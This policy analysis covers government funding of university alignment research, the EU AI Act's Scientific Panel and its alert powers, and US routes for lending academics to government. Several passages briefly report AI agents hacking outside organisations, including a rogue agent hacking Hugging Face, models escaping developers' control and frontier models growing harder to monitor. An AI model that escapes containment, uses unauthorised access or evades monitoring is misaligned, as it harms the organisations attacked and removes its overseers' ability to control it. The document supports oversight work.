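**Findings** are the hardest to judge. Most of the 60 projects will still have been running in late 2026, so the absence of a celebrated result means very little. Research of this kind is also expected to fail quite often. Irving said that no single approach to alignment is all that likely to work, and a fund spreading £27 million over 60 ideas needs only a few to succeed.

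**Tools** can be useful sooner, because a government can run a test on next month's model even if researchers built the test for last year's. The Alignment Project is not mainly a tool-building fund, but AISI tells applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund that AISI might use their work when it tests real models. It makes sense for an academic to design the test and for a government scientist with access to the model to run it.

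The fund was poorly designed to produce **trained people**. AISI wanted projects to start within two weeks of a signed agreement, and applicants pointed out at a webinar in August 2025 that this left no time to recruit anyone. One asked whether it was sensible to budget for postdoctoral researchers at all. A British doctorate takes at least three years, so neither a six-month grant nor a two-year one can fund a whole doctorate. Grants on these terms mostly go to people who already have the skills or can apply skills from a neighbouring field. Established professors do learn a new subject this way, which is useful, but a government that wants more young researchers needs to offer longer grants.

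The **network** of experts came early and cost very little. By the autumn of 2025, AISI had alignment research proposals from over 800 teams, and its scientists had spent weeks working with the best hundred or so. This gave it a rough version of the database of outside experts that the US government lacks. AISI can't assume that these people are on call, though. They applied for grants, and may have no security clearance, a full teaching load and no wish to help in an emergency.

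**Influence** over the field was one of the project's main purposes. Irving told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that the project was a bet that little had been tried, because the world hadn't treated alignment as a problem deserving the best researchers from other fields. By that standard the first round did well, since it attracted prominent economists and physicists. The British government also gained something from the rejected applicants, since more than 700 teams spent some time thinking about its questions for free.

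It is harder to know how much of this was new work. Silverstein and De Luca had already developed their optimiser, so the money extended their existing research and directed it towards safety. Academics are also good at describing work they already planned to do in the funder's terms. The best test will be whether the winners are still working on alignment two years after their grants run out.

### Why there was no second round in 2026

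When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, both it and the government said a second round would open in the summer. The page listing the research priorities gave the same date. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* instead said that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason in the notice, but the most likely one is that the people who ran the project had left. In June 2026 Irving and two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined researchers from the alignment organisation Timaeus to found a non-profit. More of the team were due to follow. Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, say the new organisation will be based largely in Berkeley, California, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Clark (2026) also reported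 the move in *Import AI 461*. A fund that depends on government scientists to read proposals, work with applicants for a month and support the winners can't easily run without them.

Money may also have played a part. The first round awarded the whole £27 million, which had taken a public appeal to raise, so a second round would have required new fundraising. Irving and colleagues now want $100–150 million for their non-profit, around three or four times the size of the Alignment Project, and will presumably approach some of the same donors.

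The departures fit the timing better, since the promise came before them and the notice came after. Money is a weaker explanation because new partners were still joining in February. AISI also does not seem to have lost interest in universities, since it still planned to fund them in some form.

Whatever the cause, the change did harm that doesn't appear in any budget. A mathematician who had spent the spring preparing for the second round learned that AISI's plans can change within six months. Academics choose research topics years ahead, and they will be slower to move into a field if they think the money might disappear. The change also affected the first winners, because some of the scientists who knew their projects best left four months after the awards. Irving planned to continue advising AISI, which should help a bit.

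### Smaller grants, and other countries' versions

AISI has run two smaller schemes, including its first, the Systemic Safety Grants. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, so the whole scheme cost at most £4 million. The projects deal with what happens when hospitals, financial markets and transport systems come to depend on AI. This work suits universities well because studying how banks fail, or how nurses use software, doesn't require a frontier model's weights. Companies have less reason to do it because the harm would mostly fall on others.

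The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on urgent security problems, such as stopping attackers from getting round a model's safeguards. AISI set up the fund because it thought AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for keeping them safe. According to AISI's *Grants*, a team should hear back within about eight to ten weeks of applying, including about two weeks of work with a research sponsor. That is quick for academic funding, and the Alignment Project's planned timetable was no slower despite its larger grants. Most of the time in funded research goes on the research itself, so a government can't save much more time by speeding up the paperwork.

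In all three British schemes, the body that sets the questions also employs people who might use the answers. Canada separates these roles. When it created its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, it gave research led by academics to CIFAR, a research charity that already ran much of the country's AI funding. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, took on projects that the government directs. Canadian academics therefore have more freedom to choose their questions, and officials have another way to get work done that no professor would propose. However, findings from CIFAR projects take a less direct route to people who can act on them. Canada's institute and CIFAR also joined the Alignment Project, which gives Canada a share in many more projects than it could have selected alone.

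The United States has funded AI safety in two different ways. In 2023 the NSF launched a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Academics proposed projects and other academics reviewed them. Peer review is a good way to find sound science, but the NSF doesn't test or regulate AI models, so nobody there needed the answer to a particular question.

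The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sets a technical goal, pays several teams to pursue it and pays others to test the results. Its GARD programme, announced in 2019, looked for ways to protect AI systems from deceptive inputs, such as a pattern on a sticker that makes a camera system misidentify an object. The teams publicly released a testing platform, a software toolbox and datasets, and by 2024 DARPA was passing the results to the Pentagon's central AI office. GARD is the clearest case here of a government paying for AI security research and getting something it could use. But it took about five years, and much of the work was on image recognition, so the tools don't transfer directly to today's frontier models.

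American officials have wanted to do more of this. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch. The White House wanted DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, together with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Including the Center was sensible because it tests models and could use the results.

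### The case for funding

The best reason for a government to fund university research is probably that companies neglect some important questions. Irving used to think that most safety research belonged inside AI companies, which have the models and the computing power, but later called that "a bad take". Some work is best done there, such as anything that needs full access to a frontier model's internals or the largest training runs. But Irving argues that company researchers come to see this work as the part that matters, and that their safety research now covers only a narrow range of strategies. Irving and colleagues add that most of those strategies are purely empirical. Developers try a method, see whether it works on current models and fix what breaks, which may not tell them when the method will stop working.

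Irving now runs an organisation that does the neglected kind of research, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is still plausible. A developer under pressure to release its next model will prefer a method that helps this year to a theorem that might help in five years. The UK government seems to accept this. The AI minister told Parliament that the project supports "further foundational research", alongside AISI's own study of whether models could escape human control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

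Funding can also have benefits that last after the money stops, because a professor who has learned to think about alignment will supervise students and review papers on it for decades. Government teams can be less durable than they look. Several members of AISI's alignment team, for example, left together. But a single round of short grants brings only a little of the lasting benefit, which is a reason for steady funding.

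A government that funds university research also gets published methods. Other researchers can check them for mistakes, developers can adopt them, and small countries that could never afford their own fund can use them for free. Officials have a much harder time finding mistakes in confidential advice. The exception is work that would help an attacker, which a government should commission under different terms or do itself.

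### The case against, and some replies

The most common complaint about funding university research is that results take too long, and it's a fair one. A grant awarded today won't help a minister who has to decide about a new model this week. Milestone reports and being able to call the researcher help somewhat, but a government that relies on these is in effect using the professor as an adviser.

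The better reply is that some findings, such as the one on poisoned training data, will still be useful when the next model appears, however long the experiment took. Governments should therefore fund university research into how AI systems work in general, not into what one particular model can do. Irving is also hopeful that some theory could move fast. Nobody yet knows whether the missing pieces are good definitions, on which a strong theorist might make progress in six months or a year, or deep new mathematics, which could take decades.

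Academics may also answer a different question from the one the government has. Journals reward novelty, and so did AISI, which asked for proposals that "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". But much of the work a government needs is incremental, such as running last year's test on this year's models, finding out why the scores changed and keeping the software working. Very few professors will build a career on that. Research sponsors can pull a project closer to what officials need, but they can't make maintenance appealing to academics, so a government should contract it out or use its own staff.

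The most serious objection is that a grant gives the researcher no right to see a company's models. AISI could offer cloud computing and credits for using models through an API, but academics can get roughly the same things elsewhere in smaller amounts. Access may well get worse. Irving and colleagues expect some of the most advanced models to stay out of general use for long periods, and think developers may refuse to share them with outsiders who haven't invested heavily in security. In some cases, others besides the developer may also have a say in who gets access. This is part of their reason for building one large organisation, which can spread the cost of good security over many projects in a way that a university department with three people on a £450,000 grant can't.

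Some projects don't depend on access to a frontier model; Bergemann and Morris, for example, can do most of their work without it. For others, AISI could act as a go-between, because it has what it calls "priority access to top models". An academic could develop a method on an open-weight model, and AISI's staff could then try it on a closed one and report whatever the developer allows. This would work only if AISI has staff free to do it and its agreements with the companies cover such work. The academic also couldn't directly investigate strange results, which are often the start of interesting science.

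## What does a government get from a panel of academic advisers?

A panel gives a government informed opinions when it can't wait years for an answer. The members already know their fields, so a good panel can respond within weeks, and they keep their university jobs, so the government doesn't have to pay their salaries. But most panels meet only a few times a year and run no experiments, so their advice depends on what the members already know and what officials and companies let them see.

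### How a panel turns a question into advice

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, and works in a fairly typical way. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the group receives a request or chooses a topic itself. A secretariat then works out what the advice should cover. A separate team gathers evidence, and the group weighs it and writes recommendations. Its latest advice, from November 2026, is about governing AI for safety, security and human agency.

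Whoever sets a panel's question strongly influences its answer. A minister who asks how the country can become a leader in AI will get a different report from one who asks which models are dangerous. A panel that can choose its own topics can also raise problems that officials have missed or would rather not discuss.

How members reach agreement also affects the advice a government gets. When everyone has to sign the same text, any member can refuse to sign until an awkward sentence is made vague. A majority vote can produce a clearer warning, but the minority may then publicly dispute it.

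Most governments do not have to act on a panel's report. A few panels have a legal right to a decision by a deadline, but officials can still decide not to act.

Some AI panels advise ministers on national strategy, and others help a regulator enforce the law. International panels assess published evidence for many governments. A professor could sit on all three kinds, but the government learns different things from each.

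### Councils that advise on strategy

Canada's National Council on AI dates from October 2026 and is too new to have a track record. Its 13 members are few enough to have a conversation with a minister, but they can't include a specialist in every serious risk. If the minister wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, the council could probably say whom to ask, which is useful in itself.

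The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises the White House on all areas of science and technology and is due to produce a report on AI risks. Many of its members run or invest in technology companies, so academics would supply only part of the advice. The council has direct access to the president's staff but can't force a developer to answer its questions. To learn what an unreleased model can do, it would have to rely on what companies and government agencies choose to tell it.

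The US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board in April 2024 with 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and a few academics. That November, the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out what AI developers, cloud companies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids should each do to use AI safely. The government disbanded the board in March 2025, two months after a new president took office.

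A minister or president who can create an advisory council by announcement can usually close it the same way, without having to show that its advice was bad. If a new government does this, officials lose touch with the council's members just as that government is deciding what to do about AI.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel is harder to abolish because the EU AI Act requires it. The Act sets rules for AI in the EU, including rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as frontier models. The Commission's AI Office enforces those rules with advice from the panel.

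The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed. Choosing them took almost a year, while the UK AI Security Institute chose 60 research projects for the Alignment Project in less than seven months.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The areas include testing what models can do, protecting model weights from theft and measuring how much computing a developer used for training. Members can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one.

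The panel's nationality rules are stricter than those of most scientific bodies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries gets one to three members, provided it has suitable applicants and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

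According to the European Commission's list of members, every EU country has at least one member on the panel, and Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without one. Seven countries have the maximum of three, so Belgium has as many as Germany or France. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the rules allow.

These rules probably reduced the panel's expertise. If Germany's fourth-best applicant was stronger than another country's best, the panel still had to take the weaker candidate. However, the rules apply to nationality and members can live anywhere, so the panel includes three current University of Cambridge academics, who count as Irish, Italian and Spanish. The limit on outsiders probably matters more, because most frontier AI companies are American, but the panel still has some well-known outsiders, including Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI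 Auditing*.

Most members work in universities, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

The panel's job is to warn the AI Office about dangerous models, help it develop tests, and advise it on which models pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk large enough to affect the whole EU. Developers of these models have extra duties. The panel can also help national authorities that supervise AI products.

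For most tasks the Commission consults the chair and appoints one member as *rapporteur*, or lead author, with two others as contributors. Advice from a panel of 60 may therefore be mainly the work of three people. A small drafting group is sensible for a panel that size, but an official should find out who did the work before treating the advice as the consensus of European science.

### How the panel raises an alert

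The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a particular model. It goes through these steps:

1. Members come to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal test for systemic risk. As the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" in that test if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
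2. They write down the facts, their reasons and a contact at the developer.
3. A majority of the whole panel votes for the alert. At full strength that means 31 members.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks begin only once it has received it.
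6. If it decides to act, it informs a board of member states. It can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for changes. Three panel members advise the Commission on what to do.

The two-week deadline is an advantage because few advisory panels can force an official to decide anything by a certain date. But the official doesn't have to do what the panel wants. Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page, is more encouraging because it describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". If the two differ, the article is binding.

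The European Commission's regulation also does not explicitly require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert without acting. The Office does have to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, although explaining a dismissed alert seems more important. Ignoring a warning from 31 experts would still embarrass the Office, especially if the model later caused harm.

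The hardest part of issuing an alert might be getting 31 votes. The few members who study cybersecurity would have to propose an alert about a model's hacking abilities, then persuade lawyers, economists and roboticists to support it. The panel's voting rules can allow for a *silence procedure*, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. That would help when members are busy, but a majority is less convincing if it includes people who never read the proposal.

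### What members can see

The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a developer. The rapporteur for a task makes the request, and a third of the panel (20 members) has to support it. The rapporteur must show that the task can't go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to accept or refuse, taking account of the developer's trade secrets.

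If the developer's documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur first has to explain how the team will keep the information safe, and the AI Office can refuse access if it sees a security risk.

This could cause a problem with alerts. Three members might read a developer's internal test results and conclude that a model is dangerous, but they would need 28 colleagues to vote with them, most of whom couldn't see the evidence. The three could perhaps describe it in general terms. Members who begin an alert on their own initiative may be even worse off, because only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request information.

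Panel members get access to a model only if the Commission appoints them as evaluators. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations on its behalf, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

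The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, lets the Commission appoint panel members directly as evaluators. Other outside evaluators normally have to answer an open call or go through a procurement procedure. The Commission can ask a developer for access to the model's source code, its weights and the machines it runs on, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

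| Role | Number of people | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel member | 60 | Published evidence, and what the AI Office tells the panel in confidence |
| Rapporteur or contributor | Usually three per task | Documents that the Commission obtains from a developer for that task |
| Appointed evaluator | As many as the Commission appoints | The model itself, possibly including its source code and weights |

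On paper, an appointed evaluator could have far better access than almost any academic or independent tester has had so far.

An evaluator must also meet stricter conditions than an ordinary member. The Commission reviews the evaluator's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months and checks for proper information security. A professor whose department has ordinary office security might fail that check. The developer can also object to the choice of evaluator on certain grounds.

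It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers on a model that a developer keeps in-house. Such a model may be the most important to examine, since it might be more capable than any the public can use. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. These incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises a broader reading by an analyst named Farrell, who argues that the Act deals with systemic risks throughout a model's life, including the first and main stage of its training. On this reading, the Act allows some oversight of a model that its developer plans to release in the EU, but a developer might still avoid scrutiny by saying it has no plans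 to release the model there.

### What the members are paid

Members get a fee only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested, though the Commission covers their travel costs.

The Commission doesn't seem to have published a daily rate for the panel, but what the EU pays other outside experts is a good guide. The panel's rules refer to an article of the EU's financial regulation on paying such experts. An EU agency that hires experts under that article pays them at most €450 a day, according to CINEA's *Experts*. The European Commission's general guidance gives the same rate and normally limits an expert's earnings to €90,000 over four calendar years. At €450 a day, that allows 200 days of work, or about 50 days a year.

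If all 60 members did ten paid days a year at €450, their fees would total €270,000. That excludes travel and support staff, but it is well below the average Alignment Project grant of around £450,000. A panel is probably one of the cheapest ways to get 60 specialists to look at a problem. However, frontier companies pay far more, so €450 a day will attract only people who want the job for other reasons.

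Under the fee rules, a member who spends two weeks investigating a worrying model without being asked earns nothing, even if the work leads to an alert. That investigation might be the most valuable work anyone on the panel does, since the AI Office can't request a warning about a danger it hasn't noticed.

National authorities can use the panel too. They apply to the AI Office, which decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and, if so, has three members appointed to help. The country may have to pay fees at the same rate as the Commission, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Access to the panel might be worth more to Malta than to Germany, because a small country could not hire 60 AI specialists itself.

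### What the panel has done so far

The panel had an urgent subject almost immediately. The AI Office's powers over developers began on 2 August 2026, days after a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed models that had escaped their developers' control, AI that helps to improve AI, and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

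The panel then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked in which cases models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

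This is the clearest example so far of the panel's advice reaching a company. It took at most six weeks from the special meeting, which is very quick compared with funded research. However, the Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel. Any competent regulator would have asked how many incidents there were, so a question about how to measure whether a model is still monitorable would be better evidence that the scientists made a difference.

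The panel first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. It spent the afternoon deciding what to work on in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The European Commission mentioned no alerts and no evaluation by panel members in its account of that meeting. The chair and vice-chair had met the board of member states and the EU's Advisory Forum a few days earlier to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

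The panel's first six months show that such a panel can be slow to start, even during a crisis. The Commission had planned it for more than a year, but its members were still working out their topics after the AI Office had begun to enforce the law. It is too early to judge the panel as a whole because its term is two years.

### Panels that assess evidence for many governments

A government with few AI experts can use the *International AI Safety Report* without setting up its own panel. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and around 100 experts contribute to each edition. They summarise what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce those risks, but they don't recommend policies.

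The report is probably the best place for an official new to the subject to start. It separates points on which experts agree from those they dispute, so a minister can tell whether an adviser's view is unusual. Officials can also use the list of contributors to find experts to call. But the report draws mainly on published evidence, so it contains little about models that companies haven't yet released. It is also always somewhat out of date, because it comes out once a year and the field changes monthly.

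The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report. The panel covers similar ground to the Safety Report, but its members come from many more parts of the world. Countries that took no part in commissioning the Safety Report may find the panel's findings easier to accept because the UN is involved. The UN's involvement also gives governments with no AI institute of their own some say over who assesses the evidence.

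Neither panel will answer a question about one country's hospitals or power grid, so a government that wants such an answer needs advisers who know its institutions.

### When advice leads to a decision

Government decisions are difficult to trace to a panel because officials consult many people and ministers rarely say whose argument persuaded them. The best examples of influence come from panels that had to produce something specific.

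In the United States, a task force of 12 people from government, universities and private organisations designed the National AI Research Resource and delivered its plan in January 2023. That October, President Biden ordered the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot in line with the task force's recommendations, and the pilot started in January 2024. Going from a report to a working service in a year is fast for a government. But the pilot received far less than the $2.6 billion in the plan and had to rely on existing machines and contributions from companies.

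The European Commission appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They worked through comments from nearly 1,000 participants and published the final version in July 2025. Three weeks later, the Commission and the member states accepted the code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code now affects how the largest AI companies test their models.

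In both cases the government had already decided to act and needed experts to work out how. The experts also didn't need secret information about a particular model. A general report on AI risks is much easier to ignore, because the official who receives it may have no decision to make. The report from the US President's Council may be easy to ignore for the same reason, unless the White House already has a decision in mind.

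A government is more likely to get something useful from a panel if it asks for a draft rule, a test or a list of questions for a company. The EU panel, for example, contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, although this was a much smaller piece of work than a whole code of practice.

### What panels do well

Panels cover many fields at once. In the Institute for Law and AI's scenario of stolen model weights, a government would want to hear from a biologist, a computer security expert and someone who has studied how models lose their safeguards. The EU panel has people in most of the relevant fields who have already signed confidentiality declarations. Hiring the same range of people as civil servants would take years, and most of them would have little to do between emergencies.

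Selecting a panel also gives a government a list of other qualified experts. The Commission has to keep a reserve list of qualified applicants who weren't appointed, and the list lasts for the panel's term. The United States lacks a list of outside experts, and an open call for advisers would be a cheap way to start one.

A panel can also make a decision easier to defend. If the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model, the company will hire good lawyers and may complain to its own government. An alert from a majority of 60 independent scientists would help the Commission show that it had a technical reason. The nationality rules make more sense for the same reason. They may keep out some excellent people, but all 27 EU countries have at least one citizen on the panel.

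The EU has also made the panel more credible by putting interest groups in a separate body, the Advisory Forum. The forum has 174 members from companies, civil society and universities, plus five permanent institutional members, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). Companies can make their case there without having a vote on whether one of their models is dangerous.

### Where panels fall short

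Panel members have very little time to give. If each of the 60 gave ten days a year, the Commission would get 600 days, about as much as three full-time employees would provide. The members are excellent, but they can't run a serious evaluation of a frontier model in short breaks from teaching.

The Commission seems to accept this. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission also hired several external specialists, including METR, to help regulators spot signs that models might escape human oversight. A contractor with full-time staff can do the repetitive work that a panel can't. The panel could then advise on what to test and whether the results are believable.

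Advisers without private information also have to guess or believe what a company tells them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other organisations argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as how much computing a developer used or what its tests found. Some panel members know how to do such checks, but they would also need time and access. Security clearances for members solve part of the access problem for some American panels, such as the JASON group of scientists, but these cover the government's secrets and not a company's.

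A panel may do harm if ministers treat it as a substitute for looking more closely. A government can announce that 60 leading scientists are advising it and then ask them nothing difficult. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a panel that was working well, since a lot of good advice is confidential. One sign that a panel is working would be that officials sometimes publish advice they rejected.

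The Commission could fix several of these weaknesses without changing the Act. It could pay members for time spent on alerts they start themselves, perhaps up to a yearly limit. It could promise to give written reasons whenever it closes an alert. It could also check some members' security arrangements now and put those members on standby as evaluators, so that the first serious alert isn't delayed by weeks of paperwork. Even with these changes, a member who examined a model would still be a temporary evaluator with a full-time job elsewhere.

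## What changes when a university lends a researcher to government?

A university can lend the government a researcher for a year or two and keep the person's job open. Unlike a panel member, a researcher on loan works in a government office every day, and so can test models, read confidential documents and talk to officials before they make decisions. The university has to do without the researcher during the loan, which can take months to arrange.

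### What a borrowed academic can do

Already working inside government matters most for pre-deployment testing. A panel that meets a few times a year would miss a testing window of less than a week, like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A professor on loan would already have a login and some practice with the testing software. A secondee on the AI Security Institute's testing team could presumably also have the team's early access to models and its insight into how companies develop them, as long as the developers' agreements allow it.

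A borrowed academic can also answer questions that are too small to justify convening a panel of 60 experts. Suppose an official drafts an agreement that gives testers "full access to the model". The academic, working alongside the official, can point out that this might not include the version without safety training. That omission could determine whether the test is worth running.

An academic with a security clearance can combine knowledge of AI with classified information. For example, a cybersecurity researcher might know that a model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, and might learn from intelligence reports that a hostile group is looking for that flaw in hospital systems.

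The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has borrowed academics, whom it calls rotators, for decades. *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that rotators generally do the same work as permanent staff in similar posts. NSF often pairs a rotator with a permanent official to combine knowledge of the latest science with knowledge of how the agency works. One employee told GAO about a rotator who took a senior post without such a partner and was less effective throughout the first year. This is only one anecdote, but it is plausible.

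### What the university loses and what comes back

The university loses a teacher, a supervisor and often the head of a research group. The government usually repays most of the salary, so the university can hire someone to give the lectures. Replacing the supervisor of a half-finished doctorate is much harder. NSF pays for up to 12 trips home a year so that the researchers it borrows can keep their research going, though most have taken fewer.

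Some universities are reluctant to lend researchers to government. An expert told the Institute for Law and AI that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for government service, even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice.

The academic returns with contacts in government and a better idea of which research officials would use. Someone who has tested frontier models can also teach students how to do it, which few professors can do now. But they can't publish confidential results or tell colleagues what an unreleased model did.

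American law also bars people who have worked on a specific matter for the government, such as a particular research programme, from ever representing anyone else before the government on that matter. MIT's lawyers interpret this more strictly for some part-time government staff, saying they can't work on the same matter at all after returning to MIT. The Institute thinks MIT may be overcautious. Even so, a professor whose whole career is in AI testing might reasonably hesitate to spend a year on it in government.

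### The American routes

The United States has three main ways to bring in an academic temporarily. Only an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is a true loan, because it rests on an agreement between the agency and the university. An agency can also appoint someone directly as an expert or consultant, or use *Schedule A*, a collection of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring rules. The table is based on the Institute's comparison.

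| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profits, after at least 90 days in their job. For-profit companies and independent researchers are excluded | Anyone with the right expertise, including company staff | Usually anyone, but one version is only for university faculty |
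| Who pays | The agency and the lender agree how to split the cost | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody if the person waives pay | The agency, on the normal federal pay scale |
| How long hiring takes | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Potentially quick, but internal reviews can slow it down | Usually weeks or months |
| What work is barred | Formal supervision of federal staff, such as appraisals and discipline | Supervision, final policy decisions, work that regular staff do, and filling in for missing staff | Depends on the version, but generally little |
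| How long it can last | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | No limit for occasional work, two years for most work above half-time | From 30 days, renewable once, to four years |

A loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits a professor who wants to test models full-time. The Act sets no salary cap of its own, and the professor stays on the university's payroll. OPM, the government's personnel office, also allows part-time and occasional assignments. The main weakness is that either side can end the loan at any time, so a university that needs its AI experts can call them back. OPM advises 30 days' notice.

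An expert or consultant appointment has drawbacks for testing models. If an agency already employs people to test models, a consultant may not be allowed to join them, because that is work for regular staff. The consultant could advise on a new kind of test or review the results. The pay cap is also a problem for well-paid computer scientists, but unpaid consultants can keep their university salary. Agencies have made few such appointments. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in 2021.

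The faculty version of Schedule A may be the most underrated option. It allows up to 130 working days a year, or about 26 weeks, and needs no agreement with the university. A professor could spend every summer testing models and teach for the rest of the year. But the agency has to pay the full cost.

*Special government employee* is a status an agency can give someone it has hired, not a separate way of hiring them. Anyone the agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period can qualify. The agency decides whether they qualify before they start, and the status can save time if the normal ethics rules would have caused a delay. Special government employees can draw a government salary and their usual one for the same days, and they face looser limits on paid teaching, speaking and writing. They still can't work on anything that would directly affect their own finances or their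 employer's. For example, a professor whose university was bidding for a testing contract would have to stay out of the decision.

### Clearances and citizenship

An academic on loan to government needs a security clearance only for classified work, but some of the most important AI tests may involve such work. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon might rely on classified information about how such weapons work.

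An interim clearance can cut several months from the wait for a full one, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the holder can't do much. Agencies also have different rules on past drug use, and may take weeks or months to accept a clearance granted by another agency. A new Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000, which is small compared with the salary of someone waiting for it.

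The citizenship requirement is a bigger obstacle because waiting doesn't solve it. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities in 2022, according to a White House report cited by the Institute. The government can sometimes give non-citizens limited access to classified information without a clearance, and Schedule A lets agencies hire them when no qualified citizen is available.

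An agency could reduce the problem by keeping as much testing as possible unclassified. A foreign professor could then write and run a hacking test on a public model, and cleared staff could repeat it with classified details added. This takes more work, but the agency would have far more professors to choose from.

### A professor lent for a year

Suppose an American computer science professor agrees to spend a year testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The dates below are invented but follow the Institute's estimates.

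| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Center and the professor agree on the job, and the professor asks the university for leave |
| February to June 2027 | Lawyers negotiate the agreement, and officials check for conflicts of interest. The professor applies for a Top Secret clearance in March |
| July 2027 | The professor starts work, and spends the first few weeks on training and getting a building pass and a computer |
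| August 2027 to May 2028 | The professor tests models, including unreleased ones if the developers agree |
| June 2028 | The professor hands over the work and goes back to the university |

NSF's 2017 figures give a rough idea of what borrowing a researcher costs. That year, 63 of its 162 rotators earned more than the top federal executive salary of $187,000, and more than half of the 63 worked in its computing or engineering directorates. Their average salary was about $224,000. The example uses that salary, adds 25% for benefits, and assumes that the university pays 10%, as NSF generally requires. Its living allowance and travel costs are NSF's averages per rotator.

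| Cost | Government | University |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | $252,000 | $28,000 |
| Living allowance | $19,000 | – |
| Trips home | $7,000 | – |
| Clearance | $5,000 or more | – |
| Total | About $283,000 | $28,000 |

The actual cost would be higher because most of these figures are in 2017 prices. For comparison, NSF's average cost per rotator in 2017, across all subjects, was about $241,000.

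The timetable is a bigger worry than the price. If the clearance took a year, it would arrive in March 2028, when the professor would have only four months left. Until then, the professor could do only unclassified work or whatever an interim clearance allowed. Even without that delay, settling in and handing over would take up part of the year.

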